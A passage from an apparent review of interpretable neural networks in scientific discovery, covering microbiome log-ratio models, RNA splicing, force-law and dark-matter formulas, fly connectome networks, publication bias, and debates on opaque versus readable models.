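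Gordon-Rodriguez and colleagues found that CoDaCoRe selected mostly the same bacteria for Crohn's disease on ten different training sets. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Variable selection in balance regression with applications to microbiome compositional data*, found it less reliable. They used real bacterial data but generated the diagnoses from a balance they had chosen, so they knew which bacteria mattered. CoDaCoRe missed more of the right bacteria when these were highly correlated with one another. In simulations with fewer bacteria, its selections varied considerably, and some bacteria switched between numerator and denominator.

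Ma and colleagues also compared the sparsest model from each method on ulcerative colitis patients from the same study as DeepCoDA's bowel disease data. CoDaCoRe's model had an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.90 for the model from their own method. However, they allowed CoDaCoRe only one balance, which they acknowledge may have disadvantaged it.

A short ratio can also predict poorly in new patients. Prins, Hidding and colleagues (2024), in *Limited predictive value of the gut microbiome and metabolome*, used CoDaCoRe to predict which of 79 patients with inflammatory bowel disease would respond to either of two drugs. Over 100 random splits, ratios of bacterial species had an average test AUC of only 0.59. They then built a combined ratio from the species that CoDaCoRe had selected most often, and its AUC was 0.71. The higher figure may be inflated, because patients in each test set had influenced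 which species CoDaCoRe selected in other splits.

At another hospital group, the ratio for one of the drugs, vedolizumab, was associated with the opposite outcome, and adding it to the patients' clinical information made the predictions slightly worse. Only 19 patients there had taken vedolizumab, so the reversal could be due to chance. Even so, a doctor would have no good reason to use the ratio.

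### The reporting template

Quinn and colleagues propose that a paper should describe a readable network in a table, with a short justification for each choice. They completed it for DeepCoDA as follows, here with one column for each module:

| Property | Biomarker discovery | Localization |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Learn log-ratios from data on bacteria | Make the interpretation of each log-ratio local |
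| Input | Counts of bacteria | Log-ratios from the other module |
| Output | Log-ratios | Prediction |
| Shape | Fully connected and linear, so that each unit is an untransformed log-ratio | Fully connected and linear without depth, to limit overfitting |
| Feature engineering | Logarithm of each input, because log a − log b = log(a/b) | None |
| Constraints | Lasso penalty, so that each ratio has fewer bacteria; coefficients that sum to zero, so that numerator and denominator have equal weight | None |
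| Localization | None | Self-explaining network |

The table lets a reader trace the model from input to output in a minute or two, and the justifications make the design easier to criticize. But one entry lists no hidden layer in the localization module, while the original paper gives the module a hidden layer of 16 ReLU units. Without that layer, each weight would be a linear function of the log-contrasts, and the whole network after the log-bottleneck would be exactly the formula with 20 coefficients.

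Quinn and colleagues say that the template does not cover data collection, preprocessing, training, tuning or verification. For medical studies, they also recommend the existing guidelines TRIPOD, for reporting prediction models, and PROBAST, for assessing their risk of bias. The template's omission of preprocessing is important for DeepCoDA because the researchers had to replace every zero with a small number before taking logarithms.

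The template also records the purpose of each constraint but not whether it worked. For DeepCoDA, it lists the purpose of the lasso penalty as reducing the number of bacteria per ratio, but omits that some ratios kept 144 of the 153 bacteria. Another row for the trained network could give the number of bacteria in each ratio, the leftover sum of the ratio's coefficients, and how much the patients' scores change with a new random seed.

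## Discoveries made with interpretable networks

An interpretable network can produce three kinds of result. It may recover a known fact, which tests the method but adds nothing to the science. It may produce a hypothesis that nobody built into it. The third kind is a hypothesis that a new experiment then confirms, as the CRISPR experiment partly confirmed P-NET's hypothesis about the gene MDM4. Confirmed hypotheses are the rarest, and the clearest examples come from a study of RNA splicing.

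### What makes a cell skip part of its RNA

A cell's RNA copy of a gene consists of exons and introns. Splicing removes the introns and joins the exons, but the cell sometimes skips an exon. *Deciphering RNA splicing logic with interpretable machine learning* (Liao, Sudarshan and Regev, 2023) investigates how an exon's own sequence determines whether the cell includes it.

To generate their data, the researchers built more than 300,000 versions of a small gene with three exons, identical except for a stretch of 70 random letters in the middle exon and a barcode to identify each version. They put these genes into human cells and counted how often the cells kept the middle exon. If 30 RNA molecules include the exon and 10 skip it, its inclusion score is 30/40 = 0.75.

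Their network has separate filters for inclusion and skipping. Each side has 20 short filters, which read six letters at a time, and 8 long ones, which read 30 letters together with a prediction of how the RNA folds. A filter slides along the exon and computes a strength at each position:

strength = log(1 + e^(match + position))

Here "match" measures how well the letters fit the filter, and "position" is a learned adjustment for that place in the exon. The strength is never negative. The network then adds up the strengths on each side and predicts

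inclusion score = T(total inclusion strength − total skipping strength)

where T is a small network that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A reader can plot T to check that it rises with the difference.

Liao and colleagues penalized the total strength to keep the list of active filters short, and added another penalty to make the position adjustments vary smoothly. They also trained the short filters first, because the long filters might otherwise have learned simple patterns that a short filter could represent. The finished network was about as accurate as two standard opaque networks. It also predicted splicing well in earlier experiments with other genes and cell types, after Liao and colleagues adjusted one number for each experiment.

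Many filters matched known biology. Inclusion filters resembled the binding sites of SR proteins, which promote inclusion, and skipping filters resembled those of hnRNP proteins, which promote skipping. Two patterns among the long skipping filters were new. One is a stem loop, in which the RNA folds back and pairs with itself to form a short double strand. The other is a long stretch with few Gs. Both reappeared when the researchers changed the random seed and the split between training and test data.

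Liao and colleagues tested the effect of the stem loop by changing single nucleotides in an exon that contained one. A mutation on either side of the stem broke a base pair, and the cells included the exon much more often. Both mutations together restored the pair, and the cells went back to skipping the exon. This shows that the stem's shape matters, because the double mutant restored the shape without restoring the original sequence. They found the same result in four other exons.

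To test the other pattern, they changed one C to a G in each of four exons with few Gs, and inclusion rose every time. This evidence is a little weaker because the new G could have created a signal that the network had not learned, although they chose mutations that barely affected the network's other filters. Changing the same C to an A or a U would be a useful control, because it should have little effect if Gs are what matters.

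The researchers also considered whether these patterns made the RNA harder to sequence. That would have lowered the count of molecules with the exon but not the count of molecules without it. Their data instead indicated that the cells were skipping these exons. Why the cells do so is still unknown. An unidentified protein may recognize the patterns, or the patterns may change the distance between the two ends of the exon.

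### Patterns in DNA and the rules for combining them

Transcription factors are proteins that control genes by binding to short DNA patterns called motifs. Ordinary networks can predict where these proteins bind, but they often spread one motif over several filters. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) presents ARGMINN, a network designed to keep each motif in one filter.

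ARGMINN's training procedure penalizes filters in the first module that respond to the same letters. At each position, it finds the most active filter. If another filter is active nearby and overlaps with it, the penalty is the product of the second filter's activity and the total absolute weight that each filter places on the shared letters. For example, an activity of 2 and overlapping weights of 3 and 0.5 give a penalty of 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. If either filter has no weight on the shared letters, the penalty is zero. The constraint is soft and still allows two filters to split a long motif in half.

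The second module uses attention to combine the motifs. Every attention layer takes the filter outputs directly as input, so unlike in the text classifiers discussed earlier, a high attention score corresponds to a particular place in the DNA and the motif found there.

When trained on data for the protein REST, ARGMINN recovered both halves of REST's motif and the spacing between them, which is either zero or about 9 to 14 letters. For the protein FOXA2, it found motifs of three protein families that biologists already associated with FOXA2. On simulated REST data, ARGMINN classified 90.9% of sequences correctly, compared with 73.4% for ExplaiNN, an earlier readable network that only adds up the strengths of separate motifs. On real data, ARGMINN was competitive with less readable networks but did not outperform them.

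Tseng and colleagues also used the learned rules to design new DNA sequences that should be accessible to proteins in liver cells. ARGMINN and three other models predicted that the designs would work about as well as natural sequences. But models trained on similar measurements can make the same mistakes, so the designs still need to be tested in cells.

### Force laws from networks that pass messages

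Physicists have a helpful starting point for readable networks, because the total force on a particle is the sum of the forces from all the others. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, built this structure into a graph network, which represents particles as points and their interactions as links between them:

acceleration of particle i = V(particle i, sum over j of E(particle i, particle j))

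The network E computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. The network V turns the summed messages into an acceleration. If E learned the force, V would only have to divide by the particle's mass.

Nothing in this equation forces the messages to be forces, so Cranmer and colleagues tried to limit the information in them. They compared messages with 100 numbers, messages with only as many numbers as the space has dimensions (a bottleneck), and messages with 100 numbers and an L1 penalty. They trained these networks on simulated particles, then measured how well a weighted sum of the true force components matched the most variable parts of the messages. The table gives the R² for each case:

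| Simulated force | 100 numbers | Bottleneck | 100 numbers with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, two dimensions | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gravity-like 1/r², two dimensions | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gravity-like 1/r², three dimensions | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| Electric charges, two dimensions | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |
| Electric charges, three dimensions | 0.013 | 0.980 | 0.002 |

Even a perfect match identifies the force only up to a linear transformation. For example, if the force has components F₁ and F₂, the message components could be F₁ + F₂ and F₁ − F₂. Summing the messages keeps all the information about the total force, and V can undo the mixing.

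To get a formula, the researchers applied symbolic regression to E and V separately. This makes the search much easier. If each network has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once would mean a billion times a billion combinations, while searching separately means only two billion formulas. For the springs, the program found

message = 1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

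where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles and r is the total distance. This is almost exactly (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which is zero when r is 1. The simulated springs had a natural length of 1, so they should indeed exert no force at that distance.

Cranmer and colleagues write that the L1 penalty produced the messages that correlated most strongly with the force, but for electric charges the correlation was close to zero. The L1 networks also made the best predictions in most of the simulations, so predictive accuracy would be a poor reason to trust their messages. A physicist who did not know the force law could not have compared the messages with the true force.

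### A new formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues then turned to a problem without a known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how dense the matter around each halo is from the halos nearby. Their data were 215,854 halos from a simulation of the universe. They used the L1 version of the network, and its messages appeared to contain only one informative number. Symbolic regression gave

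e = sum over neighbors of (C₄ + M_j) / (C₅ + (C₆d_j)^C₇)

excess density = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M)

Here M is the halo's mass, M_j is a neighbor's mass, d_j is the distance to that neighbor, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. The excess density is 0 at the average density and 1 at twice the average. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula the researchers designed by hand.

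The hand-designed formula was a fairly weak baseline. It has three fitted constants instead of seven, and it counts every neighbor within 20 units equally and ignores the rest. Some of the improvement may come from letting a neighbor's influence fade gradually with distance.

In a harder test of the new formula, Cranmer and colleagues left out the densest fifth of the halos, repeated the whole procedure, and got a formula of the same form. On the omitted halos, the network's average error was 0.142, up from 0.063 in training, while the formula's error rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula therefore captured something that holds at higher densities, whether or not the message has a clear physical meaning. The researchers left a detailed interpretation for later work and had not tested the formula on the real universe.

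### Unexpected charges in a dusty plasma

In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) applied a similar design to real particles. They suspended 9 to 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimeter wide, in a plasma, a gas containing free electrons and ions (charged atoms). The spheres pick up electric charge and repel one another. Ions streaming past also form a wake below each sphere, so two spheres need not exert equal forces on each other.

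Three small networks divide the horizontal acceleration of each sphere into parts:

acceleration = forces from other spheres + force from surroundings − drag × velocity

The first network receives the distance between two spheres, their heights, and an indicator of each sphere's size. The second receives one sphere's position and size indicator, and the third receives only the size indicator. Heavier spheres float lower, so the researchers used average height as the size indicator in place of the unknown masses.

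The model had an R² above 0.99 on test data in all five experiments. Yu and colleagues point out that this supports only the sum of the model's three parts, since errors in the parts could cancel. They therefore estimated each sphere's mass in two ways. They got the first estimate from the third network, using a known law of drag to find the sphere's diameter and hence its mass. They got the second from the forces between spheres, using the first network. For two spheres at the same height, these forces should be equal and opposite, so the ratio of the spheres' accelerations gives the ratio of their masses. The two estimates agreed well, although the training did not require them to.

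The model recovered the unequal forces that theory predicts, but its results disagreed with the standard theory of how the spheres gain charge. In that theory, charge is proportional to mass to the power 1/3, so a sphere with eight times the mass has twice the charge. The fitted power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 across the experiments, and at 0.80 the heavier sphere would have more than five times the charge. Yu and colleagues found no explanation. They considered collisions between ions and gas atoms, but these should push the power below 1/3.

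To check that the method had not produced the discrepancy, the researchers simulated spheres that obeyed the standard theory, and the model recovered the correct charges. The discrepancy is therefore probably real, but some doubt remains because they calculated the charges by fitting a standard formula to the learned forces, and the fit had visible systematic errors. They also report that the power increases with gas pressure, but the five experiments covered only three pressures.

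### How animals and people learn from rewards

Psychologists usually describe learning with equations they write by hand, so any habit nobody has thought of is left out. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Li, Benna and Mattar, 2025) instead fits very small recurrent networks to the choices of individual monkeys, rats, mice and people. A recurrent network keeps some values from one step to the next, so it can store information about past choices and rewards.

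The networks for animals had only one to four units. A one-unit network's memory is a single number, which corresponds to the current preference between two options. The researchers could therefore plot how each outcome changes the preference, with one curve for each combination of choice and reward. Readers interpret these curves rather than the weights, which number about 40 even in a one-unit network.

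The small networks predicted choices better than classical models with the same number of remembered values. Some of the patterns they learned were familiar. In one monkey, an unrewarded choice moved the preference towards indifference, as in a standard model of trial-and-error learning.

Other patterns were new. In the monkey's network, the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option, rather than towards zero as in the usual account of forgetting. Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.8, the other has 0.5, and the chosen option's value moves halfway after a trial without a reward. It would fall to 0.4 in the usual account but only to 0.65 in the network, so the monkey would still prefer the option that had just gone unrewarded. In another task, some rats and mice became indifferent when a reward followed an unlikely event, though classical models predict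 a stronger preference.

Li, Benna and Mattar tested the new kind of drift by adding it to a classical model. The revised model predicted the monkey's choices better than one with the usual drift, and almost as well as a network with two units. This shows that the network's advantage could be described simply, as a different kind of drift. But the data came from earlier experiments, and only two monkeys had done that task. A new experiment could test situations where the two kinds of drift predict opposite choices.

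### Predicting a fly's vision from its wiring

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) asked how much a wiring diagram reveals about what each nerve cell does. Their network has 45,669 units, each representing one cell in the fly's visual system, and about 1.5 million connections copied from microscope reconstructions. The strength of each connection is the number of contacts between the two cells multiplied by a factor shared by all pairs of the same cell types. With 64 cell types, this sharing leaves only 734 adjustable parameters.

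The researchers trained 50 such networks to detect motion in videos, without recordings from real cells. They compared the ten best networks with results from 26 earlier studies. Biologists already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to darkness, and the typical prediction of the ten networks was right for all 32. The networks also correctly identified the cell types T4 and T5 as motion detectors.

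Networks with the same wiring but random parameters also predicted well whether cells prefer light or darkness. They failed to predict which cells detect motion in which direction, so that prediction required training on the task as well as the wiring.

The wiring and the task together still did not fully determine how each cell type responds. In real flies, a subtype called T4c detects upward motion. Some of the 50 trained networks reproduced this, some made T4c detect downward motion, and others gave it no preferred direction. The average task errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The correct group had the lowest error, but its 0.4% advantage over the group with the opposite direction would be weak evidence without recordings from T4c. The networks with the correct direction also had the right responses in two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, so measuring one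 cell type can settle how several respond.

The networks also suggested that five little-studied cell types, including TmY3, may detect motion. Lappalainen and colleagues did not test this in flies, and there is reason for caution because their best group of networks wrongly predicted how another type, Tm4, responds to brief flashes. *Differential temporal filtering in the fly optic lobe* describes a later simulation with only 138 adjustable numbers, set using measured responses. Such a model can fit known cells more directly, but those measurements can no longer test it independently.

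*Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* shows how predictions made from a fly's wiring could be tested. Researchers used the wiring to predict which classes of cell would respond to particular odors, then measured the responses to eight odors. The measurements closely matched the predictions, while simulations with shuffled wiring did not reproduce the differences between classes. Biologists can sometimes do this without a trained network. *Connectomes* describes how they traced the connections of a cell type called LT52, guessed its function from them, and tested the guess with recordings from living flies.

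### Few hypotheses have had a new test

The main results fall into the three groups as follows:

| Subject | Known facts recovered | New hypotheses | New experiment on the hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA splicing | Binding sites of SR and hnRNP proteins | Stem loops and stretches with few Gs cause skipping | Mutations in nine exons supported both |
| DNA motifs | Both halves of the REST motif and their spacing | Designed sequences will be accessible | None; predictions from other models |
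| Simulated particles and halos | Spring and gravity-like forces | A formula for density around halos | None; test on denser simulated halos |
| Dusty plasma | Unequal forces between spheres | Charge depends on mass in an unexpected way | None; simulation and two estimates of mass |
| Learning from rewards | Drift towards indifference without a reward | Drift towards the other option's value | None; comparison of models on existing data |
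| Fly vision | Responses of 32 cell types | Five more cell types may detect motion | None |

The studies in earlier sections follow a similar pattern. ScIReN (2026) recovered some known relationships in soil. The tumor-specific networks suggested new groups of thyroid cancer patients, but these groups still need independent confirmation.

The splicing study is the only one of the six in which researchers changed the proposed cause and observed the effect. A hypothesis with an empty cell in the last column may still be correct. The dusty plasma result, for instance, comes from real measurements and has passed two demanding checks.

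### The role of purpose-made data

Liao and colleagues attribute part of their success to their data. In natural genes, exons have different surroundings, and their sequences also have to encode proteins, so many features occur together. Random sequences largely remove these correlations. Each six-letter pattern also occurs often enough to study. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 such patterns and 65 positions for one in a 70-letter stretch, so a given pattern should occur about 300,000 × 65/4,096 ≈ 4,800 times across 300,000 sequences. The experiment's design therefore removed much of the identifiability problem before the researchers trained a network.

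The plasma researchers did something similar on a smaller scale, using a magnet under the spheres to keep them moving. Spheres that stay in place provide little information about how the force changes with distance. Each experiment needed at least about nine spheres, since smaller groups tended to settle into a rotating crystal. Their 15-sphere recording lasted only 49 seconds, so varied motion mattered more than recording length.

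The other studies relied on large amounts of existing data. The fly network depended on years of microscope work, and on 26 studies to check it. The small recurrent networks needed 500 to 3,000 choices from each animal to beat classical models. Li, Benna and Mattar reduced this to 350 in one task. They trained a large network on data from all the animals, then trained a small network to imitate its predictions for one animal.

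Medical researchers rarely have such data. P-NET used data from only about a thousand patients, and researchers can't randomly assign genes or gut bacteria to people to separate the effect of one factor from another. The success with splicing is therefore weak evidence that a similar network would find causes of disease in patient records.

### Failures and unpublished results

A readable model can look convincing and still fail in a new group of patients. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* describes a case involving decision trees rather than a neural network. The model used three blood measurements to predict which COVID-19 patients would die. It was more than 90% accurate in a separate group of Chinese patients but failed in Dutch patients.

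The paper that recounts this case also presents its own model, built from the same three measurements plus age and sex. The model's AUC was 0.91 in the patients used to build it and 0.88 at the earliest time point in a second group, but only 0.60 in a third group. All three blood measurements were medically plausible, so a doctor who read the model would have had little reason to expect the failure.

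Failures like this may be underreported. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, studied research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluids and related systems. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned good or bad results, 220 mentioned only good ones and none mentioned only bad ones. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat standard methods, 60 had compared against a weak baseline. These papers were about speed and accuracy, so the proportions may not apply to interpretable networks, but the incentives are similar because a team whose readable network reveals nothing new has little to publish.

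*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) finds that overfitting and publication bias inflate reported accuracy most when samples are small. This is a particular concern for medical networks, whose datasets often include only a few hundred patients.

Selective publication makes it impossible to judge from published successes how often interpretable networks lead to discoveries. If 100 teams trained interpretable networks and five made a discovery, a reader might see only those five papers. This doesn't cast much doubt on the stem loop result, because the mutations tested it directly. McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the results before anyone knows them. For an interpretable network, the plan could state how the researchers will choose which filters or units to test, how many they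 will test, and what result would count against the interpretation.

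## When an interpretable design suits the question and when it does not

Instead of using an interpretable network, a scientist who wants to learn from data can train an accurate opaque network and use only its predictions, train an opaque network and then analyze what happens inside it, or let an AI agent propose and test mechanisms. The best-known argument for interpretable models concerns courts and hospitals, where a wrong prediction can harm someone, so parts of it may not apply to science.

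### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who make such decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. The argument has five premises:

1. A post hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model everywhere. If it did, it could replace the model.
2. Users cannot tell where the explanation is wrong. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and it may rely on different inputs even where the two agree.
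3. A correct explanation may still leave out too much. A map of the pixels that a network used can look the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".
4. Opaque models make it hard to find errors or to allow for information that the model lacks.
5. An interpretable model with about the same accuracy usually exists, at least when the inputs are meaningful.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The score also does not account for how serious the current crime is, and some judges may not know this. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and earlier offenses were about as accurate as COMPAS.

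Rudin supports the fifth premise with the idea of a Rashomon set, which contains all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one. Limited data often allow many such models, and a large and varied set probably includes a simple model.

Rudin says the argument mainly concerns high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. The first three premises apply equally well to science, since a scientist who misreads a model may also misunderstand nature. Much of the fourth applies too. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data helped much more, because doing so exposed false assumptions about how the data had arisen.

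The fifth premise is a problem for science. A judge can use any accurate, readable model in the Rashomon set, but a scientist wants the one that matches nature, and when the set is large, the data are not enough to identify it. If 50 simple models predict a disease equally well from different genes, picking the most readable one does not make its genes the right ones. Rudin considers this variety useful because experts can choose a model they find interpretable, but a scientist who did this would be choosing the answer to the research question.

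A bad hypothesis also tends to do less lasting harm than a bad score that adds years to someone's time in prison, because a biologist can often discard the hypothesis after one experiment.

### When a network only has to suggest an idea

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they establish whether the ideas are true. Duede argues that a network's opacity matters when scientists treat its output as a finding, but not when the output only suggests what to investigate and the evidence comes from elsewhere.

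Duede's first example is from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric properties of a knot and an algebraic one called its signature. Researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then measured how strongly each input affected the error, and three quantities stood out. Mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured how it relates to the signature. After finding counterexamples, they revised the conjecture and proved this theorem:

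|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

Here c is a constant, and the volume and the injectivity radius are two more geometric properties of the knot. The proof does not use the network, so the theorem's certainty does not depend on where the idea came from.

The researchers did need to know which inputs mattered. Duede replies that the inputs already had a meaning and that the researchers could have found the important ones by retraining the network on different subsets of them. This is fair, but it means that the method depended on interpretable inputs even though the network was opaque.

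The second example is weaker. A network predicted where aftershocks follow an earthquake with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the standard theory. Its predictions closely followed three known measures of stress in the rock, and Duede describes this as a new physical insight. But Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, point out that some of the same researchers had already reported an AUC of about 0.85 for these measures a year earlier. A logistic regression with two parameters and a single stress measure matched the network, which had 13,451 parameters.

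Mignan and Broccardo did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.86, by using two quantities that seismologists can measure more directly:

log-odds of aftershocks = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

Here r is the distance from the rupture and d is the average slip, both in meters. Since 2.32 is twice 1.16, the formula depends only on d/r². The model's output falls to 0.5 at about 24 km for a slip of 1 m and at about 49 km, twice as far, for a slip of 4 m. The formula is still a crude forecast, because only 5.4% of the places it flags at that cutoff had aftershocks, the same share as for the large network.

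This criticism does not refute Duede's principle, but the earthquake study is not an example of an opaque network finding something that a simple model would have missed.

In *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, Boge and de Regt raise a different difficulty, that a network may rely on a quantity for which scientists have no concept. They describe a network that learned to recognize a new particle in simulated collisions from basic measurements such as momenta and angles. Physicists usually look for such a particle by calculating a quantity called invariant mass. To test whether the network had learned to calculate it too, researchers reweighted the collisions so that every invariant mass was equally common, and the network began to fail.

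That test was possible only because physicists already knew about invariant mass. If the network had relied on an unfamiliar quantity, they would not have known what to remove. They could still have used the network's predictions to find the particle, but without understanding how it differs from the background. An opaque network is therefore most useful for discovery when scientists can turn its predictions into a hypothesis in terms they understand.

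### The cost in accuracy

Recent comparisons suggest that the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model depends on the kind of data and on which interpretable model a researcher picks. Many people believe that interpretable models are less accurate, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, still describes this as the general trend. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy must be traded for interpretability.

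For small tables of data, the cost can be very low. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, introduce TICL³, which gives each sample its own linear formula. It starts from TabICLv2, an opaque model that can make predictions from a new table without further training. TICL³ fits one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole table. For each new sample, it finds up to 400 training samples that TabICLv2 represents in a similar way, fits a second linear model to the errors that remain among them, and adds the two sets of coefficients. The researchers ran 386 evaluations on four collections of datasets, with at most 1,600 training rows each. These are the average accuracies:

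| Model | Readable | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | No | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| TICL³ | Yes | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | No | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine (additive) | Yes | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

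TICL³ scores 1.1 percentage points below the opaque model on average and beats CatBoost, while logistic regression scores 6 to 11 points below the opaque model. A researcher who tried only logistic regression would greatly overestimate how much performance is lost by using a readable model.

TICL³ is only partly readable, however. Its coefficients add up exactly to the score for each class, but they do not show why TabICLv2 treated certain samples as similar. An input with a coefficient of zero may still have affected which samples it treated as similar.

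Eisenberg and colleagues also used simulated data in which they knew the relevant inputs for each sample. On a scale from 0 to 1, TICL³ averaged 0.54 at identifying them, the best of the readable models. But four post hoc methods applied to TabICLv2 did better on all four tasks, sometimes narrowly, with LIME averaging 0.71. The researchers do not treat these methods as direct competitors, because the methods' scores do not produce any prediction. A scientist who wants to know which inputs matter in nature may care more about finding the right inputs than about whether the scores produce the prediction. On these tasks, less faithful explanations of a better model identified the relevant inputs more accurately.

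Other studies of tabular data report similar findings on accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that roughly matched opaque models on most of the datasets tested, though boosted trees did slightly better on one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression were the most accurate at predicting quantities. For classification, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's properties did not reliably predict which would be, so researchers have reason to try several. Methods designed to produce very compact models took much longer to train. The study did not include opaque models, so it does not measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

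Images and sequences have no ready-made meaningful inputs, so the results vary more. Rudin reports that prototype networks for photographs are about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from. Liao and colleagues' splicing network was also about as accurate as opaque ones, but the readable formula for images of cells made about nine times as many errors as an ordinary image network.

Opaque networks dominate on very large datasets. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) acknowledge in *From Observation to Insight* that the major successes in protein folding and weather forecasting came from models that give predictions without explanations. A network small enough for a person to follow would have to leave out most of what such models learn.

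### Reading an opaque model after training

Researchers can also use mechanistic interpretability to try to work out what a large network has learned. This approach goes further than most post hoc explanation because it studies the computations inside the network. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

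The approach has worked well on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences. Posner and colleagues describe studies of one such model, ESM-2, in which sparse autoencoders found, without labels, features that match binding sites and recurring structural patterns. Not needing labels is an advantage over a visible neural network, whose designer has to name the units in advance. However, as with the images of cells, the researchers could recognize these features because biologists already knew the patterns.

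Models of single cells have been less informative. According to Posner and colleagues, the models' attention patterns reflect which genes are active together, not which genes control others. The models also do not outperform simpler methods at predicting what happens when an experiment changes a gene.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest failure. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples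 of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which omits the distance. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, relative positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the transformer's design. The original version divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

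With 100 positions, the network's internal activity closely encoded the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse (R² of about 0.998) but encoded the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it was the other way round, and the R² for the force rose to about 0.999. Basic mechanics suggests why. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

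Suppose a planet moving directly away from the sun was at 1.0 and is now at 1.2. Without gravity, it would next be at 1.4. If it is at 1.37 instead, gravity accounts for the 0.03 difference. A network that is given only two positions has to calculate gravity's effect, while one that is given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of an orbit are both correct, so the data alone could not determine which one a network would learn. A single constraint, limiting how many positions the network was given, was enough to settle it, but networks given more positions made more accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues concede that they could find the force only because they knew to look for it. Their planets also all orbited the same sun, which is a simpler problem than the original one.

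Posner and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot count on extracting an explanation after training and need to encourage one during training. They propose "mechanistic world models", built from reusable mechanisms that each combine some entities with a rule for how those entities change. Their proposal is a design for future systems, and it extends the argument for interpretable design from small networks to very large ones.

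Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are more optimistic about interpreting trained models, but they want researchers to separate several questions that are easily confused. Suppose a feature in a protein model becomes active at binding sites. Researchers should first ask whether a single feature is the right thing to study, since the information may be spread over many. They should then ask whether the model uses the feature, because a network can contain information it never uses. Even if changing the feature alters the predictions, they still have to find out what it computes and how it works with other parts. Finally, they should check what stays the same in a retrained model. Individual features may change from one autoencoder to the next while larger groups remain stable. All the answers also depend on the method of measurement.

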